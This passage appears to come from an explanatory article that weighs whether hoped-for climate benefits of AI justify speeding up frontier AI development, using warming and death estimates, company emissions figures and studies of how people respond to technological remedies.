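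Suppose, despite all this, that slowing frontier AI delayed the IEA's entire saving by two years, the longest extra time Amodei suggested spending on safety. The world would then emit an extra 2.8 billion tonnes. The IPCC's best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45°C, so the extra warming would be:

2.8 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45 ≈ 0.0013°C

At the current rate, the world warms by that much in less than three weeks.

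Someone who expects AI breakthroughs would object that the IEA's estimate of the saving is far too low. So suppose that a future AI system could end all carbon dioxide emissions from burning fuel as soon as it arrived. These emissions are about 35 billion tonnes a year, so delaying the system by two years would add 70 billion tonnes, or roughly 0.03°C of warming.

That would still cause deaths. If the World Health Organization's estimate of 250,000 climate deaths a year corresponds to about 1.5°C of warming, and deaths rise in proportion, 0.03°C would cause about 5,000 deaths a year, or 500,000 over a century. That is 1 in 16,000 of the world's 8 billion people. On these figures, a two-year slowdown would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 16,000. The WHO left out many causes of death, but multiplying its figure by ten would only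 raise the threshold to 1 in 1,600.

This calculation does not cover a permanent ban, which would give up any climate breakthrough from AI instead of postponing it. It also leaves out new medicines and other benefits of AI, which might be better reasons for speed than the climate. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is close to zero could reject a slowdown on almost any estimate of AI's benefits.

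### A bet on a breakthrough

A more persuasive version of Schmidt's bet would rely on new technologies rather than on cruise ships or office heating. In 2023 the IEA estimated that about 35 per cent of the emissions cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 would come from technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage. Governments have spent decades negotiating and emissions are still high. If frontier AI made research much faster, it might produce cheap carbon removal, better batteries or a practical fusion reactor. All the world's data centres, including those that don't run AI, cause only about 0.5 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions from burning fuel. Even a modest chance of success could justify emissions that small.

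This argument is reasonable, and Joshi's review does little to refute it, because companies cannot yet have case studies of future inventions. But it is an argument for accepting AI's emissions, and someone can accept those and still want AI developed slowly enough to keep it under control. An AI system that could redesign the world's energy supply within a few years would have to be extremely capable, and people may lose control of a system like that. Anyone who relies on such a system to rescue the climate also has to take the warnings about it seriously.

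Hattiangadi and colleagues argue that if AGI is not coming soon, the hope that it will solve climate change is a poor reason to hurry its development. They write that the world must cut emissions by 18 per cent before the end of the decade to have even a slim chance of avoiding climate catastrophe, and they see little reason to expect AGI in time. They are too strict about the deadline, because an invention that arrived in 2040 could still prevent a great deal of warming. But governments can't plan on an invention nobody knows how to make, and in the meantime they could install more solar panels, which already work.

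Even a successful invention would need factories, permits and buyers. Solar power became cheaper than coal years ago, but many countries still burn coal. A very capable AI might also help with politics and construction, but the more of the world's decisions people hand to it, the closer they come to gradual disempowerment.

Companies' emissions are another reason to be sceptical. Writing for Project Syndicate, Elsayed-Ali (2025) notes that Google and Microsoft often advertise their use of AI for sustainability, while Google's own emissions have risen by 48 per cent and Microsoft's by 29 per cent. AI is already using electricity, but the hoped-for breakthrough may not happen.

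### Does the promise persuade people?

Polls give only indirect evidence of whether people believe that AI will solve climate change. Most Democrats in the Annenberg survey expected AI to harm the environment, so most of the party that cares more about climate change is evidently unconvinced. Professionals may be more receptive. The Jakarta Post reported that participants at New York's Climate Week in September 2026 paid more attention to claims that AI can help with the climate. The article's writer welcomed this as a more balanced discussion but warned against greenwashing by technology companies.

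Experiments on other technological remedies suggest that hearing about a remedy can make people either less or more willing to act on climate change. Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) told Americans about ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Some of these descriptions made climate change seem less threatening, which slightly reduced support for cutting emissions. But Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) found that Germans who learned about cooling the planet with reflective particles spent more of their own money on offsetting emissions, perhaps because the idea alarmed them. A promise that AI will fix the climate could have either effect, depending on whether listeners find it reassuring or alarming.
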